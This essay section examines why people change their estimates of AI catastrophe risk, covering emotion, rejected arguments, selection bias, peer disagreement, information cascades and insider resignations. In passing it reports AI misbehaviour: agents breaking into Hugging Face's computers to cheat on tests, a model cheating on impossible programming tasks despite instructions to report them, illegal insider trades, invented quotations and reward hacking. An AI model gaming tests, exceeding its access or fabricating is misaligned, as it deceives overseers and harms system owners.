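Some people accept the argument for years before it troubles them. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in the autumn of 2026, describes one such case. In 2022 the writer found an essay by Yudkowsky frightening and intellectually convincing, but did little about it. The writer later took a job at an AI safety organisation and chose a p(doom) of 5% to 15% by feel. Even then, the idea that an AI might break out of a laboratory during a test seemed ridiculous to the writer until the Hugging Face incident.

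The writer gives several reasons for the change, some stronger than others. In the incident, agents did something the writer had dismissed as absurd, so it was strong evidence against the writer's view of how AI behaves. It would have been less surprising to someone who had read METR's report on escaping agents two months earlier.

The writer also lost trust in the developers. OpenAI seemed not to know what its own systems were doing and, in the writer's view, disclosed things only when outsiders forced it to. This should matter to anyone who had relied on companies to notice trouble and stop. But the writer had never trusted the companies much, and judges OpenAI's rivals the same way largely by assumption. OpenAI's later openness with outside investigators also counts somewhat in its favour.

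The writer's timelines had also shortened. Society might cope if it had five or ten years to react, but the writer now takes seriously the possibility that it has between six months and two years. The post is still less despairing than its title. The writer calls a serious loss of control the default outcome but thinks people will more likely than not avoid it.

The last reason is that the danger came to feel real. The writer had felt that because nothing like this had ever happened, it never would, and calls this feeling "a protective emotional buffer". Feelings aren't evidence about AI, so a more vivid sense of danger doesn't by itself justify a higher estimate. But the writer's earlier estimate of 5% to 15% was also based on feeling, and if the sense of safety had made it too low, losing that sense corrected the error.

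Carlsmith has written at length about this gap between belief and gut feeling. When he first heard of AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. Years later he worked on the subject and believed the arguments, but he still had a gut feeling that normal life would continue. He used to treat that feeling as a warning that the arguments might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because he thinks gut feelings are a poor guide to things people have never experienced. A young man on his way to war may agree that the trenches will be horrible and still be shocked by them, and people who have always known that they will die are shocked by a terminal diagnosis. Grace told him that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935.

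Carlsmith noticed the same thing when he tried the new language models of 2023. He had expected them to improve quickly, but part of him was still astonished. His friend Trevor Levin suggested calling this "noticing your non-confusion". Carlsmith's astonishment showed him that his gut feelings had not reflected something he already knew. It gave him little reason to change an estimate that already accounted for the improvement.

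His examples show that the absence of fear is weak evidence of safety, and by the same reasoning its arrival is weak evidence of danger. One reader of the forum post replied that METR's report on Anthropic had given them the same feeling. That report is about the speed of research, while the Hugging Face incident was about misbehaviour, so the two people came to the same feeling through evidence about different premises. Fear has more to do with whether people act. The forum writer already believed enough in 2022 to justify doing something, but did little until the belief became frightening.

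Bengio describes a stronger obstacle to accepting the danger than a weak imagination. He had built his career and his sense of himself on the belief that his work was good for humanity, and now he had to question that belief. He writes that people in this position tend to brush such thoughts aside or look for reassuring arguments. Time reported that he took all winter and much of the spring of 2023 to adjust, and he compared the experience to learning that you have been "actually building a bomb". He often thought about his grandson, then 20 months old, and some days he wished he could push the subject away.

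This makes Bengio's testimony somewhat more credible, since he reached a conclusion he had strong reasons to avoid. It doesn't show that his unworried colleagues are deceiving themselves, because a researcher can have a motive for believing that her work is safe and also have good grounds for believing it. Bengio asks people on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

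### Whose change of mind gets published

People who publish a change of mind are not a fair sample of those who think about AI. Someone who becomes alarmed has a reason to warn others, while someone who stops worrying may turn to another subject. Suppose 50 sceptics and 50 risk advocates change sides in a year, and 20 of the former sceptics write about it but only five of the former risk advocates do. Readers will see four conversions towards concern for every one away from it.

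The Forecasting Research Institute's debate avoided this problem because it recorded every participant's forecasts, whether or not they changed much. The sceptics hardly changed theirs over the course of the debate.

Memory and headlines also distort these accounts. Karnofsky, Smith and Constantin had published their earlier views, so anyone can check them. The forum writer's old estimate and Bregman's years of nodding along are recollections, and people easily remember themselves as more naive than they were. In May 2023 a BBC headline reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that.

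Several people can also change their minds because of the same evidence. Bregman and Patel published their essays two days apart, and both cite METR's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI's results in mathematics. A reader who has already taken that evidence into account should not count their changes of mind as further evidence.

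## People who came to reject the arguments

Some people who stopped worrying about AI have explained why in detail. Most of them gave up a particular argument for catastrophe without concluding that AI is safe.

### Models that don't fit the older theory

Alex Turner wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning and proved theorems about when the best plan for reaching a goal involves gaining power. He now describes himself as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". In a 2024 essay, published under the name TurnTrout, he says he misdirected thousands of hours into those theorems.

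He blames a mistake about reward. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward, and that a more intelligent system would tend to seize control of the reward signal itself. Turner answers that reward is a tool for adjusting the network, and that nothing makes it the thing the network wants. One method of this kind dates from 1992, as a commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* points out, and works roughly like this:

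change to the network = step size × (reward − baseline) × direction that makes the action more likely

The baseline is roughly the reward the system usually earns. If the baseline is 5 and the step size is 0.01, an action that earns 8 gets a push of 0.03 in its favour, and an action that earns 3 gets a push of 0.02 against it. The system does more of what scored well, but the formula doesn't show whether the system will care about scores.

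Reading Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which was meant to alarm people, also made him more optimistic. His "suspension of disbelief snapped" because so many of its arguments seemed to be vague analogies with evolution. He stopped giving weight to the idea that language models would become deceptive even if nobody trained them to pursue goals.

His claim is narrower than the essay's title. He doesn't argue that alignment is easy, and he leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act on their own. He still worries that people will turn models into agents and give them large projects, that competition will push companies to automate their decisions, and that states will misuse AI.

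One commenter asked Turner about training a general system for an extremely long time on the results of its actions, until it learned to pursue outcomes in many different situations. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", though he wasn't convinced that it would lead to doom by default. A later reviewer called the whole essay deeply confused, partly because developers had already moved beyond the methods it discusses. That criticism is unfair, because Turner had said which methods he meant, but the change in methods does make his essay less reassuring. If Borretti is right that reinforcement learning has driven most of the improvement since about 2024, the kind of training Turner set aside is now normal.

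The reviewer also had a better objection. If a training method would produce a dangerous system even when it worked perfectly, its imperfections are unlikely to make the system safe, just as a rocket with faulty navigation is unlikely to land on Mars by accident. Another commenter replied that some imperfections might help. The commenter has never taken cocaine and deliberately avoids it, even though their brain would find it very rewarding, and an AI might avoid tampering with its own reward for similar reasons. But avoiding reward tampering would remove only one way for things to go wrong, and it gives no reason to expect that whatever goals the AI has instead will be good for people.

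Language models also take instructions differently from how early writers imagined. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* cites a passage where Bostrom assumes that anyone who wanted an AI to write a program would have to supply a formal test of success. People now ask in ordinary English and usually get roughly what they meant. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Bengio, Russell and LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI would ever understand human values. AlphaGo Zero, one of the leading systems of that period, learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, so its training included nothing about human values. A language model is first trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, much of which expresses those values.

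Adrià Garriga-Alonso found this difference decisive. He had worked on AI safety at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and he quit in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He had explained why a month earlier in *Alignment will happen by default*. He saw that as models became more capable, they also became better at following their developers' intentions, whereas in the classic story, training a system hard on a proxy would give it values that people don't share.

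In one of his examples, a model playing a share trader makes an illegal trade after its colleagues hint that it should use inside information. The rate of such trades falls to nearly 0% when the model's instructions strongly discourage them and rises to nearly 100% when they strongly encourage them, so he thinks the model was only trying to please its managers. In another experiment, researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He also argued that the models of 2025 were too clumsy to hide a plot in the reasoning they write out before answering, and that nobody had seen them planning to take over the world.

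Readers gave Garriga-Alonso counterexamples. One pointed out that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when its instructions asked it to report the problem instead. Another had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and received invented ones that looked exactly like what the reader wanted. Garriga-Alonso tried the same request, attributed the result to unreliability, and conceded that it was "a bit of an update". The Hugging Face attack, which came eight months after his essay, is hard to reconcile with his description of AI as "the world's smartest 12-year-old", nice and somewhat naive, although the agents were pursuing test scores rather than world domination.

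Borretti was once optimistic for much the same reason, until he saw what more reinforcement learning did to later models. The two men agree about what language models learn from human writing but disagree about how much of it remains after further training.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made one of the largest changes. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of human extinction by AI from between 40% and 50% to between 5% and 8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, AlphaGo Zero had made him more pessimistic because it showed that capability could arise without human values. Current models turned out better aligned than he had expected.

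Dalrymple, known online as davidad, also came to believe in moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. He and Vals discuss that belief in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, along with the idea that models like Claude can settle into being good. He still expects rogue AI, but he thinks that good AIs will all be good in the same way while each rogue is different, so the good ones could prove things to one another and form a defensive coalition. He has therefore lowered his estimates for two premises, one about unintended goals and one about defeating human opposition. Even so, he ended up at roughly the 5% that Carlsmith started with in 2021, which was enough to make Carlsmith a risk advocate.

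Several researchers accept the good news but doubt that it will last. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that methods for using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI work better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will break once models are far more capable than people. A reader of *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy* similarly argues that most of the risk comes from superintelligences built a few years after the first AI that transforms the economy.

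Garriga-Alonso replies that AI developers can learn from their failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls, because he thinks progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. His optimism about alignment therefore depends on there being no sudden leap in ability. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, the models he has observed will be a poor guide to those that could overpower people.

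People can learn the same lesson from language models and stay worried. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* describes an estimate of doom that has fallen over about five years, mainly because of what language models are like. Its author still guesses that the field has done only 10% to 20% of the work and doesn't expect it to finish in time.

### A different theory of minds

Others rejected the arguments for philosophical reasons. One of them read *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014 and for about a decade regarded superintelligence with the wrong goals as humanity's greatest threat, until the physicist David Deutsch changed their mind. Deutsch holds that people are "universal explainers", able to invent explanations that no amount of past data contains. Darwin, for example, didn't calculate evolution from measurements of beaks. On this view, language models only recombine what they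 have read, and bigger ones will do the same until somebody works out how people create explanations.

The convert concluded that AI will remain a tool unless there is a philosophical breakthrough. In the convert's view, if real artificial minds do arrive, they will be persons who deserve rights, and trying to imprison them would be the surest way to start a conflict. They will also probably be morally better than us, because moral progress comes from the same process of explanation and criticism as science. The convert therefore rejects premises 1 and 3 of the argument for catastrophe.

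The convert also dismisses *AI 2027* with an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper that nobody can predict the content of a future discovery, because anyone who could would already have made it. That is true, but forecasters seldom need to know the content. In 2024, for example, someone could have predicted that AI would soon prove a famous theorem, even if they didn't know how the proof would go.

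When AI proved famous theorems in 2026, Deutsch's followers could reply that a proof isn't an explanation. Perhaps it isn't, but then machines can do a great deal of difficult intellectual work without being universal explainers, and the question is whether they would need to be explainers to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's argument requires systems that plan and understand power, but they don't have to be persons or invent anything like the theory of evolution. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were able to do so whether or not they met either description.

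An essayist at The Deep Dish similarly moved from Bostrom, whom they read in about 2016, to Deutsch. By 2025 their p(doom) had "dropped off a cliff" while AI's abilities were growing rapidly. The essay explains this by separating three things that people often confuse: intelligence (solving a broad range of problems), agency (acting in pursuit of one's own goals) and creativity in Deutsch's sense. For example, a pocket calculator solves problems without having goals, and an amoeba pursues food without being intelligent. The essayist thinks AI has become far more intelligent without gaining any agency or creativity.

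The argument about agency comes from biology. A living thing has to keep its temperature, chemistry and so on within certain limits or die. When a person's blood pressure gets too high, for example, the body relaxes the blood vessels to lower it. A language model has no such limits to maintain, and a mistake does it no harm, so the essayist concludes that it can only imitate an agent and can't want anything.

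The essay's argument about wanting may well be right, but imitation could be dangerous enough. The essayist expects "sophisticated mimicry" to be good enough for many purposes, and never quite explains why taking power couldn't be one of them. The essay's conclusion depends on a further claim that turning language models into agents would be hugely expensive and wouldn't bring anyone closer to real AGI. The claim about expense has looked much weaker since 2025.

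The essayist credits Constantin's essay on why she wasn't a doomer with first making the idea of agency seem important. Constantin has since dropped much of that essay but kept the part about agency.

The essayist raises the best objection to Deutsch's view of morality. If the power to explain things makes a mind good, humans should be good, yet they have bred and killed about two trillion animals in horrible conditions since factory farming began. A new artificial mind might eventually become wise but do terrible harm first. The essayist admits that their faith in Deutsch's ideas "has been wavering lately" but still thinks he is right that intelligence and morality go together. Readers who share the doubt but not that belief would have reason to put premise 3 back on the list.

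### Distrusting one's own reasons

The Deep Dish essayist is embarrassed by sceptics who say that technology enthusiasts have reinvented religion. Such remarks explain why someone might believe something without showing that the belief is false. This kind of explanation is different when people apply it to themselves.

A mathematician and computer scientist who had planned to work on AI safety came to reject the arguments for AI catastrophe, and found three faults in them. The first was their language. The same car can be called "self-driving", which suggests a clever driver who means well, or "pre-driven", which suggests something like a bridge that does what its builders made it do and fails when they overlooked something. The mathematician rewrote arguments about AI in the second style and could find none that was still convincing.

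The second fault was vanity. For someone with money, respect and enjoyable work, the only thing left to wish for was cosmic importance, and saving the universe from AI offered it. The third was that people who count future lives write figures with dozens of zeros, but nobody feels comfortable giving a probability with dozens of zeros after the decimal point, so tiny risks end up looking larger than they are.

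Unlike Turner or the followers of Deutsch, this person hadn't disproved a premise. They offered to make the case against AI risk itself in later posts, if readers wanted it. That is an honest way to present a change of mind, but it doesn't settle what the new estimate should be. Suppose a woman starts at 1% and hears an argument that she thinks is 25 times as likely to convince her if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. She moves to about 20%. If she later realises that vanity would have made the argument equally convincing either way, the ratio was really 1, and she should return to 1% but no lower, because having believed something for a bad reason isn't evidence against it.

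The mathematician gave a much lower estimate on a related question, putting the chance that AI safety work is effective below 10⁻⁵⁰ in what the post calls a very rough draft. That is less likely than winning a one-in-ten-million lottery seven times in a row. The mathematician had just warned that the way we write numbers distorts our judgement, and should be suspicious of this estimate for the same reason, because writing it as a power of ten hides how small it is.

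The language test is more useful, and Alex Turner (TurnTrout) proposes something close to it. Turner thinks fewer people would worry about "reward hacking" if the training signal had never been called a reward. He also objects to using the same name for a racing boat that drove in circles and for an AI that decides for itself to tamper with its score, which is what many people fear. The boat is poor evidence for that fear because developers directly trained it to drive in circles.

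But some worries pass the test. "The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat" can be restated as "the programs ran commands that gave them access to Hugging Face's computers, and past training had made such commands more likely". The second version doesn't mention intentions, but it is almost as worrying.

segyges, in *Against Doom and Pause AI*, turns this suspicion on other people, and suggests that they believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument. This could be true of many believers. It could equally be true of people who believe that technology always works out in the end, which is also an attractive story. Neither possibility tells anyone what a superintelligence would do.

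### Changes that reject no premise

Nathan Young, who worked with Grace on the survey of arguments, lowered his p(doom) from 5% to about 1% without refuting any of the arguments. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, Young (2025) says that he went by feel and wrote the post in about half an hour. His reasons were mostly trends. Expected dates for AGI seemed to be getting later, which would give governments more time. Revenue was spreading across many companies, so no single one looked likely to become too powerful for the law to control. The public was coming to dislike AI, which would make it easier to restrict.

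Young's post is easy to check against later events because it names the trends he relied on. Forecast dates for AGI moved closer again in 2026, which removes one of his reasons, but public alarm grew after Coxon's resignation, which strengthens another. Anyone who lowered their estimate to 1% because of those trends, as Young did, has reason to look at them again. People persuaded by Deutsch don't, because his argument doesn't depend on them.

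Barnett, of the company Mechanize, kept his forecast but changed his view of how bad it would be. In 2023 he wrote that people might hand nearly all work and real power to AI systems, whose values would then drift until they stopped listening to humans. He called this somewhat likely and very bad. When a critic later accused him of now welcoming it, Barnett replied that it was still his best guess at how things could go wrong, but that he should have distinguished a violent takeover from people giving up power willingly, which would probably be good or at least neutral. This dispute is about Carlsmith's last step, whether humanity's permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith had treated as 95% certain. Two people who disagree on that step could give very different values of p(doom) even if they agree on everything that will happen.

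Krishnan, in *The AI vibe shift*, claims that many risk advocates changed their minds after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. He senses "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers" and attributes it to general disappointment with the model and a year without disasters. He names nobody who changed sides, and he had never been worried himself. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a similar swing in politics. He says that by 2025 and 2026, AI's opportunities were driving many decisions that its risks had driven before. That can happen without anyone changing their mind, if politicians start listening to different people.

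### Moving back

Few of those who came to reject the arguments show signs of returning to them. Garriga-Alonso has added a note to his essay that calls a passage defending insider trading "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post". He seems to have some doubt but doesn't withdraw the argument. A forum commenter went further, saying that a year of test results was part of why their p(doom) was no longer below 1% to 5%.

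The same commenter still rejected other parts of the argument, citing a distinction of Christiano's. Yudkowsky says that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but that doesn't mean they can't learn from earlier failures. Learning from those failures makes the scientific problem much easier than it sounds, though it may not help governments much.

### Whether leaving differs from joining

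Turner, the two followers of Deutsch and, in part, Dalrymple stopped accepting a premise of the argument for AI risk. Hinton and Bengio were reacting to new models, and the forum writer who felt AI risk "in my bones" was reacting to an attack. So people seem to join the risk advocates because of events and leave because of arguments.

Arithmetic could produce this pattern even if both groups reasoned in the same way. Suppose someone gives each of the six premises a 60% chance, which multiplies out to about 4.7%. Becoming certain of one premise raises the total only to 7.8%, while deciding that the same premise has a 6% chance lowers it to 0.47%. Rejecting one premise can therefore be enough to stop someone worrying, but accepting one rarely makes someone worried unless it was the premise they had doubted. Alarming events are also easier to point to than reassuring ones, since people remember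 hearing about an attack but rarely notice when one doesn't happen.

Rejecting a premise doesn't always make people less worried. *Varieties of Doom* describes fears about AI as layers, so that people who stop believing in one outcome shift their anxiety to another. Turner did something like this when he stopped expecting AIs to become deceptive spontaneously but kept his worries about agents, states and concentrated power.

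The pattern also has plenty of exceptions. Garriga-Alonso came to reject the arguments because of how models behaved, and Young did so because of trends. Smith became more worried when he realised he had forgotten about computer code, and Robins, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, became more worried mostly because he changed his method. The two kinds of reason also overlap, since an event should change someone's estimate only by making some premise more or less likely.

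Even a clear difference between such small groups would be weak evidence. For example, six of eight people who left might name a premise as their main reason, compared with three of eight who joined. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 16% of the time even if the groups did not really differ. People who enjoy arguing about premises are also probably more likely than others to write such essays.

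The Forecasting Research Institute's long debate did not rely on people who chose to write about their views. Half of the concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited an event, the response of governments and the public to AI.

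## How other people's opinions and incentives shape belief

People also change their minds about AI because someone they respect has done so. This can be sensible, since most of what anyone knows about medicine or the age of the Earth comes from other people. It is reasonable to follow people who know something you don't if they would have said something different had the facts been different, but otherwise it is mere conformity.

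Agreement based on a few people's evidence can look the same from the outside as agreement based on everyone's. Suppose people announce one after another whether a new machine is dangerous. They start from even odds, and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. The first two people's clues point to danger, and they say so. The third person's clue points to safety, but two clues outweigh one, so she sensibly says "dangerous" as well. Everyone after her does the same, whatever their own clues suggest. A hundred people can agree because of two clues, and two such clues that agree are wrong one time in five.

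In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) uses what economists call an information cascade to help explain why more than 100 million people saw Jacob Coxon's resignation post within days. Similar posts drew 6.1 million views when Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon also had a more receptive public, because opinion had turned against data centres that spring. As Lichtenberg points out, a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Leike or Sharma.

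### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have studied the simpler case of epistemic peers, two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, and your friend gets $45. Each of you has been right equally often in past disagreements. Christensen thinks you should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

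The philosopher Adam Elga defends a general rule of this kind, the equal weight view, under which you should give a peer's opinion as much weight as your own. Suppose you and an equally good judge often disagree about which horse won a race, and each time you are 70% sure that you are right. After enough disagreements, you would conclude that you were the better judge without ever finding out who won, which Elga thinks is absurd.

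Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view, which implies that two equally able people who disagree should average their estimates. For example, a test report, read properly, might support a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous. One engineer reads it properly and says 20%, while her equally able colleague misreads it and says 80%. If they average the two, both end up at 50%, and his mistake has as much influence as her good judgement. On Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, the report still counts alongside the two opinions, so she should move less than he does. But he also thinks he read it properly, so although Kelly's view may be right about which of them is being reasonable, it doesn't help either of them find out.

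Kelly is also inclined to think that the same evidence can sometimes support a range of opinions, so two people whose opinions fall within that range can both keep them. Christensen answers with the example of two doctors who disagree about which of two illnesses a patient has. One is 65% confident that it is the first, which would call for an excruciating treatment, and the other is 65% confident that it is the second. Christensen thinks that if the first doctor admits his colleague's opinion is equally well supported, it would be wrong for him to give the painful treatment simply because he happened to reach a different conclusion.

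Philosophers disagree about this, which is a problem for both theories. Christensen told the magazine 3:16 AM that he suspects he is a bit more confident in his view than he should be according to that view. Kelly, in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, admits that he finds it unsettling when people he respects disagree with him, but he attributes this to psychology and doesn't consider it a reason to doubt his thesis.

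### Who counts as an equal

The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate had median forecasts of 20% and 0.12%. Splitting the difference could mean taking the ordinary average, which is about 10%, or averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives 1.7%. Christensen says only that people should move towards each other, not how far.

But people in each camp can deny that those in the other are their peers. Elga gives the example of two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have already argued about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and each thinks the other got most of those questions wrong. Neither therefore expects the other to be right about abortion, so under the equal weight view neither has to move halfway towards the other's opinion. Similarly, a risk advocate and a sceptic may each think the other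 has misjudged how fast AI is improving, what training does to a system's goals, and which precedents matter.

Christensen tries to prevent this by asking people to judge who has probably made the mistake without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. If a mother says her son is the best violinist in the school, you may discount her opinion because parents overrate their children, which you can know without hearing him play, but not just because you think he plays badly. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* sides with Elga here, arguing that nobody can judge impartially who counts as a peer. *Disagreement* (2012) argues that true peers are hard to find in any case.

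Forecasting accuracy provides at least one partly independent check on each camp's judgement about AI. In the institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with estimates of the risk, so neither camp can use its forecasting record to dismiss the other. This doesn't show that the two camps are equally reliable on the question of extinction.

Another excuse for dismissing an opponent's answer is that it is absurd. In a variation on Christensen's restaurant case, your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. You can keep your own answer because you have checked hers against the total, which is much more reliable than mental arithmetic. Many sceptics consider a one-in-five chance of catastrophe similarly absurd, and many risk advocates think the same of 0.12%. But a friend who had made a slip would drop the $450 as soon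 as you showed her the bill. The institute's participants had seen one another's supposedly decisive checks and still didn't accept them after eight weeks. That should make both camps less sure that the other has made such an obvious mistake.

### Why ten opinions can count as fewer than two

Many people in each camp are impressed by how many thoughtful people agree with them. How impressed they should be depends on how independent those people are. If every pair of people's errors has a correlation of r, then n opinions are worth this many independent ones:

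effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula is based on how far an average is likely to be from the truth. When n equally good estimates have errors with correlation r, the variance of their average is the variance of one estimate multiplied by (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. For independent estimates, it is the variance of one estimate divided by n. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance as the average of the correlated ones.

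| Opinions | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,300 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Ten opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones, and adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. The bottom row uses roughly the number of AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing progress. Even if their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, their agreement would be worth about ten independent opinions.

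Agreement between people is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Two doctors who have never met may both diagnose measles because the patient has measles, and their agreement is good evidence. If they both trained under a professor who overdiagnosed measles, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Nobody has measured this correlation for opinions about AI risk, but people in each camp read the same essays, hire one another and go to the same conferences, so it is unlikely to be close to zero. Sceptical superforecasters, for example, will share errors if they share a habit of expecting slow change.

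### Timelines that move together

Well-known AI commentators have tended to revise their timelines in the same direction at the same time. In 2023 and 2024, most of those who have published at least two dated forecasts of AGI moved their dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu of Mechanize was an exception. In 2025, Kokotajlo, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. These people define AGI somewhat differently, so the directions of the changes are more reliable than their sizes.

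One explanation is that they were all responding to the same evidence. In 2026, for example, Kokotajlo was reacting to faster progress in AI coding, which anyone who follows AI could see. The superforecasters on the institute's panel, who mostly belong to a different social world, also came to expect AGI sooner.

The other explanation is that commentators imitate one another. They read each other's work, appear on each other's podcasts and sometimes write forecasts together, as Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland do at the AI Futures Project. Someone who predicts a much later date than the people she admires may feel pressure to move it earlier, and may then find reasons to do so.

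The timing of changes in opinion would help to show whether people are responding to evidence or copying others. People responding to evidence should change their views soon after an important result, whoever speaks first, while people who are copying should do so soon after a prominent person does, even in a month without much news. Collecting forecasts privately before anyone sees anyone else's, as the 2022 tournament did in its first stage, would also help. People who respond to the same evidence from different starting points will usually still disagree afterwards, while people who copy will bunch around the person they are copying. They will also copy mistakes, so several commentators repeating the same misreading of a graph would be evidence of copying.

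The changes in 2025 are evidence against the crude theory that these people can only make one another more alarmed. They don't rule out imitation, since people can also copy one another in becoming less alarmed.

Both explanations are probably partly true. Either way, the revised dates add little evidence for a reader who has already accounted for METR's measurements. The commentators also need to be careful, because anyone who expects her friends to persuade her next month should move part of the way towards their view now, by the rule of conservation of expected evidence.

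### What insiders know

People who work at AI companies may have evidence that outsiders haven't seen, so their opinions could deserve more weight. Coxon's resignation shows how hard it is to decide how much more. He was a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic when he resigned on 8 September 2026. His post claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that neither company is acting responsibly, and that the danger is real.

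He was in a good position to know the first, and colleagues soon backed him up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Evan Hubinger's reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. These statements make it hard to argue that nobody inside believes this, though they don't show that every employee does.

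The second claim has less evidence behind it and rests mostly on Coxon's judgement. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), Forlini complains that he offered no emails, screenshots or examples, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News made the more exact criticism that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company's practices.

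On the third claim, an insider's judgement is still worth something, but it is a prediction. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is not a measurement. The estimate is also close to what many researchers outside the companies have said. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

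Hubinger's most informative remark was probably that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. He leads the work, so he would know, and admitting this is embarrassing for him.

Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though this was his impression and not a survey result. Senior people may have seen more alarming evidence, or the most senior may have been worried before they saw any of Anthropic's models, since its founders left OpenAI to start a company that they presented as more careful about safety. The first explanation would be better supported if the same employees became more worried after gaining access to unreleased models.

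People leave AI companies for reasons connected with their beliefs, which changes the mix of opinion there. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, expects worried employees to leave eventually and enthusiasts to stay. If 40 of a company's 100 researchers are worried and half of those 40 resign, the worried share of researchers falls from 40% to 25%, though nobody has changed their mind. A later survey of staff would find less worry than a survey of the people who left.

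The press also picks out the most dramatic departures. Suppose 5,000 people work on advanced AI, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resigning with a public warning in a given year even if the technology is safe. The chance of at least one such resignation that year is then more than 99%. If the technology is dangerous and each person is five times as likely to resign this way, the chance is almost 100%. One resignation is therefore hardly any evidence of danger. The total would be much better evidence, because it should be about 5 if AI is safe and 25 if it is dangerous. But it is useful only if someone counts the quiet departures as well as the famous ones and has some idea of how many to expect.

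### Motives on both sides

*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) notes that sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Critics also point out that jobs in AI safety depend on there being a danger, that foundations worried about AI pay for much of the research into its risks, and that saving humanity makes a life feel important. Sceptics have motives too. Huang sells AI chips, and Barnett and his co-founders run an AI company. Researchers who have spent their careers making AI more capable would rather not learn that this was a mistake, and almost everybody would prefer to believe that their children are safe.

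There is very little evidence of how much other people's opinions and incentives change what people believe. Some of the best evidence is people's accounts of their own motives. Bengio said that his wish to see his work as good for humanity had made the danger harder to face, and the mathematician who gave up on AI safety said that a wish for cosmic importance had made the danger attractive. Karnofsky thought that some AI researchers avoided the subject because they were afraid of looking unserious. These accounts show that motives can affect belief in either direction, but not how often they do.

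Money doesn't explain Coxon's warning very well. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, though, and a resignation can bring attention and respect. Amodei's case also doesn't fit well with the theory that warnings are advertising, because in 2025 he moved his AGI forecast to a later date, when an earlier one would have made his company's products sound more impressive. A better test would be to ask employees privately for their estimates before and after they sold their shares.

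A person's motives matter most when they ask to be believed on trust. Suppose an honest adviser warns about 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, so that his warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. An adviser with equally good judgement who profits from alarm, and half the time gives a warning whatever he thinks, will warn about 90% of dangerous systems and 60% of safe ones, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. If he profits from calm instead, and half the time says "safe" whatever he thinks, he will warn about 40% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. The ratio is still 4, because he gives a warning only when he believes the system is dangerous.

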